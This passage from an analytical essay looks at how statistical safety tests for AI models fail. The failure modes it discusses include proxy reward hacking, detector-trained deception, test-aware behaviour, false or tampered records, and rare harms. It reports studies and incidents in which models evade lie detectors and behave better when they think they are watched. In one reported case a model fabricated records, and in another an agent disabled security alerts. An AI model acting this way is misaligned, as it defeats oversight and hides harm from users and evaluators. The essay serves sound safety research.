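Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they usually aren't. They suspect this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Optimisation can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. Nearly all the answers above a very high threshold will then be mediocre ones that the proxy overrated, and raising the threshold further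 won't make them good.

Bounded scores rule out the catastrophic case. This is another reason to constrain the share of bad outputs, where each output counts as 0 or 1, rather than an average harm score. But a bound limits only how far one output can distort the average. Every error in model C has size 1, and together the errors make the measured share of bad outputs 19 percentage points too low.

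### Staying close to a known model

Training on an imperfect proxy can also work. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour they have seen. They therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively over the actions of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earns. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, so methods can provably avoid hacking in this sense, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves for its own method.

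In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers. The true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. High average speed goes with short journeys when people drive normally, but a policy trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the range of situations and actions that the base policy produces. They measured this with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the base policy's, minus 1. It penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better:

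| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

In all four tasks, training on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, and training with a suitable penalty did better. For blood sugar, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the penalty recovered most of the gain available from the true reward. The best penalty was χ² in every task except the pandemic one, where it was KL. However, these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a user can't identify without measuring that reward.

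The theory behind the penalty matters more for constraints, because it gives a lower bound on the true result. With all gains in standard deviations under the base policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Unlike a Seldonian guarantee, this bounds proxy error. The bound also holds for any new policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does, however the search found that policy. Using it requires measuring r, but only on the base model's outputs, which don't change during the search.

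Suppose the user in the three-model example already has B and uses it as the base. If careful labelling gives the rates in the table, the correlation between flagged and truly bad outputs is 0.94. Undetected bad outputs make up 0.5% of B's outputs and 19% of C's. That difference alone gives C a χ² divergence from B of at least 6.9, so limiting the divergence to 1 would have excluded C.

The remaining guarantee is loose. If a model is flagged no more often than B and has a divergence of at most 1, the bound guarantees only that its true bad rate is at most 12%. Lowering the divergence limit to 0.1 reduces this to 6.9%, which is still above the 5% the user wanted, and leaves little room for improvement over B.

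The bound is harder to use with language models, because the small changes per token that made it impractical to reweight old conversations can also push χ² above 50, even if the new wording is harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues show that limiting the change in each action is not enough for tasks with many steps, because small changes in dosing can add up to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Small changes can add up in the same way when an agent uses tools.

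### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a deception constraint. A developer may have a few careful reviewers who can recognise lies and many cheaper ones who can't, and who prefer a convincing lie to the truth. Cundy and Gleave studied what happens when a lie detector decides which answers the careful reviewers see.

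The dataset had about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question about it, and two answers, one true and one that contradicted the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the examples with correct labels. On the rest, simulated reviewers rated an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 5% of the time.

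The researchers then trained language models on these choices with two algorithms. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and those that a reward model scores highly are reinforced. DPO learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

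The results depended heavily on the share of lies that the detector caught in the dataset:

| Algorithm | Lies caught in the dataset | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of the lies. Below that level, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of them. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

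Simple arithmetic shows why the average detection rate is misleading. Against a detector that catches a share s of all lies, a model that lied indiscriminately would earn on average

2·(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s,

compared with 1 for telling the truth. Lying would pay only if s were below one-third. Yet GRPO produced deceptive models at detection rates around twice that, because it didn't have to settle for average lies. It could reinforce whichever lies the detector happened to miss. The detector's sensitivity on the dataset was about 70%, and on the model that training produced it was close to zero, as with A and C.

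Cundy and Gleave found that honesty was favoured when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, when training left little room for exploration, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model near an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising the KL penalty reduced deception towards zero, while a weak penalty left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected. A more accurate reward model generally made GRPO's results worse, because it better predicted which lies would go undetected.

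These results give some hope for constraints on deception, because the same procedure produced either honest or dishonest models, depending on choices a developer controls. But all of them come from one dataset, in which every lie contradicts information the reviewers could look up. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave say it is unclear whether the favourable conditions would hold for much more capable models, which may learn to exploit a detector from fewer examples. They also say that developers now often train with weaker KL penalties.

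Other work they describe also gives mixed evidence on penalising flagged outputs. Papadatos and Freedman reduced flattery by using best-of-n selection with a penalty for answers that a probe identified as flattering. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model during training for reasoning that a monitor flags can change the reasoning so that the monitor no longer flags it.

A Seldonian algorithm would put a lie detector in the safety test, where a single accept-or-reject decision exerts little optimisation pressure. The pressure comes from candidate selection, which normally uses the same sample estimate as the test. If that estimate comes from a lie detector, candidate selection trains the model against the detector, and the safety test then applies the same detector to a model fitted to the detector's blind spots.

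If candidate selection never used the detector, the guarantee would still hold, but the algorithm would return NSF more often because the search could no longer aim to pass the safety test. Cundy and Gleave similarly recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in labelling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the final system against held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts as well as its reward score. A second detector helps only as far as its errors differ from those of the first, and two probes trained on the same labelled lies may well miss the same kinds of lie.

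## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Even with an error-free measure of bad behaviour, the guarantee would have a gap, because the safety test bounds the rate of bad behaviour only under the conditions that produced the safety data. The guarantee applies to g_test(θ), the constraint function under those conditions, but the user cares about g_use(θ), its value when people use the model.

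Behaviour under test can differ from behaviour in use because the population or environment has changed, because some of the records are wrong, or because the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers have extended Seldonian algorithms to handle certain changes and errors, but these extensions don't apply to a model that detects tests.

### A different population

Suppose the streaming company's cancellation assistant harms 2% of subscribers under 65 and 12% of older ones. Older people make up 10% of the subscribers in the company's trial, so the overall rate is 3% and the assistant passes a 5% limit. The company then launches in a country where older people make up 40% of subscribers, and the same assistant harms 6% of subscribers there, which is above the limit.

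Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, call a change in the proportions of groups demographic shift. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, extended Seldonian algorithms to this case with a family of algorithms called Shifty. The user names the attribute that will change, here age, and supplies each group's share of the new population. The safety test can then weight each record by its group's new share divided by the old one. Older subscribers in the trial get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and younger ones get 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The weighted average is the rate in the new country:

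0.9 · 0.67 · 2% + 0.1 · 4 · 12% = 6%.

If the user knows the shares only within a range, the algorithm has to bound the worst case in that range. The harm rate here is 2% + q · 10%, where q is the share of older subscribers. The assistant could therefore pass if the company knew that q would stay well below 30%.

A model that Shifty returns satisfies the constraint in the new population with probability at least 1 − δ. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues), which reran the original code, summarises a further claim that the guarantee does not reduce performance given enough training data. The amount needed can be large. In the example, data from 10,000 trial subscribers would estimate the new country's rate about as precisely as data from 2,900 subscribers sampled there, because most of the harm falls on a group that made up only a tenth of the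 trial.

The guarantee also assumes that only the proportions change. If older people in the new country react differently to a guilt trip, weighting by age gives the wrong answer. Barrainkua and colleagues call this concept shift. It is a realistic worry for manipulation, since Akbulut and colleagues found different outcomes in India than in the UK and the US.

A user who can't say what will change may still be able to say how much. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove bounds of the form

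unfairness in use ≤ unfairness under test + L·B,

where B limits the size of the shift and L is the fastest rate at which unfairness can grow with it. Similar reasoning applies to a rate of harm. If at most 5% of conversations in use are of a kind missing from the test, and the rest match it, a measured rate of 3% can rise to at most 7.85%, which is the rate if every one of the new conversations is harmful. But someone has to justify the figure of 5%. That is hard for a general-purpose assistant, because, as Barrainkua and colleagues point out, the possible contexts for a language system are infinite.

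Environments can also change over time. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the usual estimate of a policy's past performance with a forecast of its future performance, and computes a confidence interval for the forecast. If an assistant's harm rate had been rising by half a percentage point a month, this method would test the rate expected next month instead of the average so far. The method requires the change to be smooth, so it wouldn't predict the effect of a company giving its agent a new tool.

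### Wrong records

Reweighting can magnify errors in the data. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), asked how many false records it takes to get a bad policy through a safety test. They imagined an attacker who knows how the test works and adds false records to the data. Each one pairs the best possible outcome with actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one, so the test gives it a very large weight.

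The researchers tried this on a small grid world and a diabetes simulator, with 1,500 genuine records and a new policy that was worse than the old one. With ordinary importance sampling, 49 false records, about 3% of the total, were enough to get the bad policy approved, while a common variant that rescales the weights to average 1 needed only one. Beyond those numbers, the test approved the bad policy almost every time. The variant isn't necessarily the worse method, because it needs fewer false records only as a result of its more accurate estimates, which start the bad policy closer to the approval threshold.

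False records can arise without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that an insulin pump with the wrong settings could produce 49 of them in a morning.

The defence, Panacea, caps the weights. The user supplies an upper limit on the number of false records and chooses how far those records may shift the test's confidence bound, and the algorithm computes the cap. In the diabetes simulation, with the rescaled weights and a strict setting, defeating the test took 65 false records instead of one. The cap can also shrink the weights of genuine records, which makes the algorithm more likely to keep the old policy.

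An unweighted count is harder to corrupt, but a few wrong labels can still change the result. In the example with a thousand held-out outputs, a candidate with 20 bad outputs failed the Hoeffding test, but would have passed if someone had mislabelled nine of them as acceptable.

An agent may also be able to change the records of its behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. In another case, an agent told not to send Slack messages disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to include monitoring notifications. A safety test that counted alerts would have found fewer violations. Panacea's limit on false records is hard to justify if the agent can edit the log, because it could alter any number of records.

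### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

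The ability matters for a constraint only if it changes what a model does. Suppose a model takes a share r of test situations for tests, and also a share f of real ones. It misbehaves at rate v₁ when it believes it is in a test and at rate v₀ when it doesn't. Then

g_use − g_test = (r − f)·(v₀ − v₁).

For example, with r = 80%, f = 10%, v₁ = 1% and v₀ = 15%, the model misbehaves in 3.8% of test situations and 13.6% of real ones. Given enough test data, it would pass a safety test that limits misbehaviour to 5%.

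There is good evidence that v₀ and v₁ can differ. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes Anthropic's tests of that model, released in September 2025. About 13% of the time, the model showed that it recognised the test, for instance by saying so or refusing to answer, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity linked to concepts such as fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

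Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explains only part of its good results. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient, and that the model isn't trying to fool anyone. That would be reassuring about its motives, but the test result would still understate its misbehaviour in use.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports similar findings from Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour and has worked with OpenAI on this question. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. The paper also reports that awareness rose from 1–2% to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The size of that rise is uncertain, because Hobbhahn gives the 1–2% figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while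 Li and colleagues cite an Apollo study in which the same model reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs.

A more direct experiment told models whether anyone might be watching. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes how researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The average difference in compliance between the monitored and unmonitored conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models. These figures show how much behaviour can vary with perceived oversight, but they aren't estimates of the gap for any particular safety test, because a stated cue is cruder than the clues in a realistic test.

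Models can also behave worse under test than in use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar cases in anonymised logs from Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Infobae, the models did worse in the test by 10.2 to 37.4 points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

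Models' success rates depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. A safety test based on this data would have been too strict and might have rejected acceptable models. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the cases were matched only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, the result means that users can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

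### Why reweighting doesn't correct for it

In principle, a model's belief that it is in a test is an attribute like age. In the example with a 3.8% test rate, the user could weight each recognised test by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and each unrecognised one by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the weighted average would be the correct 13.6%. The user would need to know which tests the model had recognised and how often it mistakes real use for a test.

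Models' written answers are a poor guide to whether they can tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models, partly with prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK. A probe on each model's activations separated MASK prompts from real conversations better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would contain such a sign.

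The probe could be detecting differences in topic or style unrelated to testing. However, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of several models in the probe's "test" direction, the models mentioned tests more often, which is evidence against that explanation.

Forkast reports that Apollo found voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. If models can recognise a test without mentioning it, GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned fewer. In its 2026 risk report, described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

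Reading a model's full reasoning may not reveal whether it believes it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In OpenAI's account of the same work, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they would be graded that researchers struggled to tell whether the models believed they were in a test.

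Even perfect knowledge of the model's beliefs would not help if the model recognised every test, because there would be no unrecognised records to give extra weight to. The server agent's stolen password raised the same coverage problem. r also depends on the candidate. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a correction measured early in training could be badly wrong by the end.

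Making the test resemble real use reduces r, but the resemblance is hard to maintain. OpenAI warns that even simulations built from real conversations can be recognisable as tests if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model's outputs showed awareness of the tests too often for the results to be reliable. This was reasonable, since a standard safety test would have computed its bound as usual and possibly passed the model.

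### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some harms are so serious that even one case in a million would be too many. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials under realistic conditions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean trials therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. At one trial a minute, that would be nearly six years of testing, though a developer could run many trials at once. With one failure, the tester would need about 4.7 million trials in total. The more conservative Hoeffding test would need about 1.5 trillion trials even with no failures.

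A limit of one failure per million conversations may also be less strict than it sounds. A model that exactly met it and had 100 million conversations a day would fail about 100 times a day.

Simulation makes millions of trials practical for some systems, but how well the bound applies to real use depends on how closely the trials resemble it. If a model detects that all three million trials are tests, the bound applies only to its behaviour when it detects a test.

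### One long run is not many trials

An agent can take thousands of actions in a single run, but those actions can depend on one another, so they can't be counted as separate trials. Suppose that in 5% of runs the server agent decides early on to collect passwords, and in the rest it never does. A tester who watches one run of 10,000 actions has a 95% chance of seeing no theft. If the tester then treated the actions as independent, they would calculate an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the share of actions that involve theft. That bound would be almost no evidence about the next run, which has a 5% chance of including theft.

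The actions in a run share instructions, memory and the results of earlier decisions, so they tend to be good or bad together. Ozisik and Thomas therefore treat a whole episode as one record.

If the actions in a run are only weakly related, they do provide more evidence than a single trial. Survey statisticians use the formula

effective sample size = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

for k runs of m actions each, where ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same run. With 100 runs of 1,000 actions and ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 actions are worth about 990 independent ones. Since ρ is hard to estimate for a behaviour that hasn't happened yet, the cautious choice is to count runs. A limit of one bad run in a thousand then requires about 3,000 clean runs, however long each one is.

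Separate runs aren't always independent either, as in AISI's July tests, but resetting the environment between runs stops one run from affecting the next.

### Testing until something passes

Thomas and colleagues' warning about retries applies even when every candidate gets fresh data. Suppose a developer produces ten unsafe candidates in a row, and each has a 5% chance of passing its own test. The probability that at least one passes is

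1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If each safety test independently has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one of twenty unsafe candidates passes is 64%. Someone told only that the final model passed at 95% confidence cannot tell how many others failed.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests. With ten tests, each uses 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the probability that any unsafe candidate passes is at most 5%. The correction holds even if the tests are not independent.

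Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 requires more data. The Hoeffding margin for 1,000 outputs grows from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points, so even a candidate with no bad outputs would fail a 5% limit. The bound after n clean trials rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n, so each candidate would need about 5.3 million clean trials to establish a limit of one in a million.

A developer who doesn't know in advance how many attempts to make can allow an error probability of δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. The total never exceeds δ, but if δ is 0.05, the allowance for the tenth test is only about 0.00005. A developer who expects to need many attempts might prefer a series that shrinks more slowly.

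If the developer learns only that a candidate failed, the corrected test remains valid on the same safety data, because the next candidate can't be fitted to it. But if the developer reads the failed outputs and trains the next candidate to avoid them, those records are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones.

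## Ways to allow for an imperfect proxy

Dividing δ among repeated tests keeps the guarantee valid, but only for the proxy. A guarantee about the goal property g* also requires a bound on the proxy error. Several methods provide one, under different assumptions. How much they help depends on whether the goal takes a lot of work to label, whether people make errors when labelling it, or whether nobody can recognise a failure from the record, as with the diamond in the vault.

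### A safety margin

The simplest method is a stricter limit. Suppose the proxy error is at most ε for every model the search can return. If the algorithm requires g(θ) ≤ −ε, then

g*(θ) = g(θ) + proxy error(θ) ≤ −ε + ε = 0.

A Seldonian algorithm with this limit keeps g* at or below zero with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument works for any goal, even one that nobody can recognise, but it requires a correct ε, which is hard to find.

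Sometimes ε comes from the instrument. If a blood-sugar sensor never reads more than 5 mg/dL too high, a user who counts every reading below 75 as low, instead of below 70, will not miss a real episode. This works because the sensor is equally accurate whichever insulin policy the patient follows. Experts can also measure ε when the list of candidates is short. With 28 options, as in the insulin experiment, they could measure the proxy error of each one and use the largest, with some allowance for sampling error.

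Measuring the error on a few earlier models doesn't work. In the example with three models and one detector, a user who had checked only A and B would set ε to 0.5 percentage points, but C's error was 19 points. Checking C as well wouldn't help. With a 5% limit on bad outputs, a 19-point margin would require a flagged rate of −14%, so the algorithm would always return No Solution Found (NSF).

For a large neural network, the worst error over all the models a search could return is usually unknown or too large to be useful. But the user only needs to know the error of the model the algorithm is about to return, and people can examine that model directly.

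### An expert audit of the returned model

In an audit, experts label a random sample of outputs from a model that has passed the proxy test. If their labels are correct and the outputs are independent, the audit bounds the true rate of bad outputs, however poor the proxy was.

Suppose experts check 200 outputs and find none bad. At δ = 0.05, the exact upper bound on the rate of bad outputs is 1.5% (about 3/n for n clean trials), while the more conservative Hoeffding bound is 8.7%. If the limit is 5%, the model passes under the exact bound, but the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) under Hoeffding's.

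The exact test passes a model with up to 4 bad outputs in 200. A model with a true rate of 1% passes about 95% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% fails about 70% of the time. Model C, which looked so safe based on the detector's results, would have about 40 bad outputs and almost certainly fail. If each check takes an hour, checking all 200 outputs would take one specialist about five weeks.

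The audit has to come after the algorithm has chosen its model because, as *Conformal Policy Control* explains, picking whichever candidate looks safest favours estimates that understate the true risk. Auditing many candidates and keeping the best would weaken the guarantee, just as testing until something passes would.

The results must not feed back into training either, or the next model may learn which bad outputs the experts miss, as models did with the lie detector. Each new model needs a fresh audit and its own share of δ.

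Audits suit goals that are expensive to label. They also help where ordinary reviewers make mistakes, provided somebody more careful is available. Users most need audits when the evidence misleads even experts, who see the same diamond in the footage of the vault as everyone else. Using a small sample partly solves this problem, because an investigation too expensive to repeat 100,000 times may be practical 200 times. The auditors can then open the vault, interview the customer or trace what happened to the money. This doesn't help with very rare harms, which would take far too many checks.

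### Adding proxy scores to expert labels

An audit makes no use of the proxy scores that the user already has. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The proxy scores a large number N of the model's outputs. Experts label a separate random sample of n outputs, which the proxy also scores. The estimated bad rate is

(average proxy score over the N outputs) + (average of label minus proxy score over the n outputs).

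The second term estimates the proxy error of this particular model, so the total is correct on average however bad the proxy is. It can therefore serve as a sample estimate of g* in a safety test. For large samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about

1.65·√(s₁²/N + s₂²/n),

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores and s₂ is that of the differences between labels and scores. If the proxy rarely disagrees with the experts, s₂ is small and a few labels go a long way.

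Model B has a flagged rate of 4% and a true bad rate of 4.5%, and the limit is 5%. In a typical sample of 3,000 outputs, experts would find 135 bad ones. These labels alone give an upper bound of 5.1%, so the algorithm returns NSF. Adding the detector's flags on another 100,000 outputs lowers the bound to 4.7%, so B passes. Getting the same margin from labels alone would take about 21,000 labels.

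For model C, the experts would find that the detector missed 19% of the outputs, and the bound would be about 21%. A bad proxy therefore saves almost no labels, but it doesn't invalidate the result.

Like the t-test, this margin is unreliable for rare events, because s₂ is zero if the experts happen to find no disagreements. A user can avoid this by putting exact bounds on the flagged rate and the miss rate separately, using half of δ for each. B would still pass, with a total just under 5%.

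A more serious problem arises when the experts and the proxy miss the same things. If neither detects a lie, the label and the score agree, and the correction is zero. More labels of the same kind won't reveal the error, so the labels need to be based on different evidence, such as a fact the tester planted in the prompt. Where no such evidence exists, the method can't detect the error.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

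*Conformal Policy Control* starts from an old policy whose violation rate the user already accepts and a new one that performs better but might be unsafe. Instead of accepting or rejecting the new policy, it limits how much more often the system may take any action than the old policy did. In situation x, the system takes action a with probability proportional to

min(π_new(a | x), β·π_old(a | x)),

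where β sets how far the system may depart from the old policy. Take the server agents from the discussion of power-seeking, with β = 2:

| Action | Old agent | New agent | After the cap | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 80% | 50% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Asks the user | 20% | 40% | 40% | 44.4% |
| Steals a password | 1 in a million | 10% | 2 in a million | 2.2 in a million |

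The agent keeps its improved habit of asking, and theft almost disappears even though nobody has labelled any thefts. The system can apply the cap without retraining either model. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β·π_old/π_new), and otherwise draws again. It would accept about one in 50,000 proposed thefts.

The method chooses β using labelled records from the old policy. It starts with a very small β, which reproduces the old policy, and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the records to estimate the capped policy's violation rate, and adds an imaginary record with the worst possible outcome as a precaution. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit, α. The cap also keeps the weights small. Without it, a single record could have a weight of 100,000.

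The theorem bounds the expected loss:

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·s.

B is the largest possible loss, and s measures the relative change in β if one record were different. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the bound is 5.95%. The theorem assumes exact weights, but finding them requires too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

This guarantee is about an average over possible datasets, while a Seldonian guarantee bounds how often training returns a model that exceeds the limit. Neither implies the other. Suppose nine datasets in ten lead to a policy that never misbehaves, and the tenth leads to one that misbehaves half the time. The average is 5%, which satisfies α = 0.05, but failing on one dataset in ten would violate a Seldonian guarantee with the same limit and δ = 0.05. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm could meet that guarantee while returning a policy that always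 misbehaves on one dataset in twenty and a policy that misbehaves 5% of the time on the rest, for an average of 9.75%.

The researchers tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first, a learning program chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. On all three datasets the method kept violations at the chosen 20%, and in some cases the program also learned more accurately than without the limit. In the second task, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

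A third experiment used a related method that adjusts a filter instead of a policy. The filter removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's medical answers and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below each target. In all three experiments the researchers could tell which outputs were violations, so none is evidence about deception or manipulation. A 60% violation rate would also be far too high for either.

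The cap does limit harmful behaviour that nobody can recognise. After rescaling, the server agent takes any action at most 2.2 times as often as the old agent did. If the old agent did something harmful and undetectable in 0.5% of runs, the capped agent does it in at most 1.1%, provided the same cap and rescaling apply in every situation. This bound is one way to get an ε for a safety margin. The method also helps with goals that are expensive to label, because one set of labels on the old policy can be reused for many new policies.

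But when a goal is hard to measure, it is also hard to know whether the old policy is safe. *Conformal Policy Control* states that any baseline will do if the user accepts its risk, and that the guarantee is only as strong as the user's knowledge of the baseline. This answer is reasonable for a company replacing a scripted assistant with a long record, but weak when the baseline is another language model that might deceive people. Long answers are also a practical problem, as they were for reweighting old conversations, because a tight cap would reject most of what the new model writes.

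### Listening to the most cautious plausible theory

The methods so far involve looking for better evidence or limiting change. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what to do when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits all the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. To be sure it doesn't underestimate a danger, the committee should listen to the member who predicts the most harm rather than take a vote.

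Their method gives each theory a prior probability and uses Bayes' theorem to update it as data arrive. Before the agent acts, a guardrail calculates the probability that the action will cause harm under each plausible theory, and blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. A theory counts as plausible if its updated probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

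For example, suppose three theories start out equally likely, and the data bring them to the following probabilities:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |

The average prediction is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action under a 5% threshold. With c = 0.01, all three theories are plausible and their highest prediction is 30%, so a guardrail that used the highest prediction would block the action.

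If c < δ·(prior probability of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest plausible prediction never falls below the true chance of harm for any action. The data need not be independent, but the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero.

This method can help in the vault case. Suppose one theory defines harm as whatever actually hurts people, and another defines it as whatever the records show as harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough c, the guardrail very probably keeps both, and if the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so. If one attempt gets through, the false records will be evidence for the wrong theory, and the protection may be lost.

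The researchers tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and dies if its reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence would require c below about 0.00005. At very low values of c, the agent rarely died, but the guardrail blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. At high values, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of options that were deadly half the time.

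The experiment also shows why a limit on the risk of each action can be misleading. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent died often when the limit allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of death. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of death, would kill it 93% of the time.

### An honest predictor

A guardrail of this kind needs a predictor that reports what it has inferred. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a predictor might be trained. The proposal comes from LawZero, an organisation that works on safe-by-design AI.

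The predictor's training data separate facts from claims. A measurement enters as a fact, but an ordinary text enters as a record that somebody said something. The truth of the claim is a hidden variable that the predictor has to infer. A user could then ask whether the diamond is in the vault, rather than what people would say about it. According to the paper, this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network may contain information that it can't express in statements.

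Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A predictor that earned a reward when people acted on its answers could learn to manipulate them. Under these conditions, the main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C·R.

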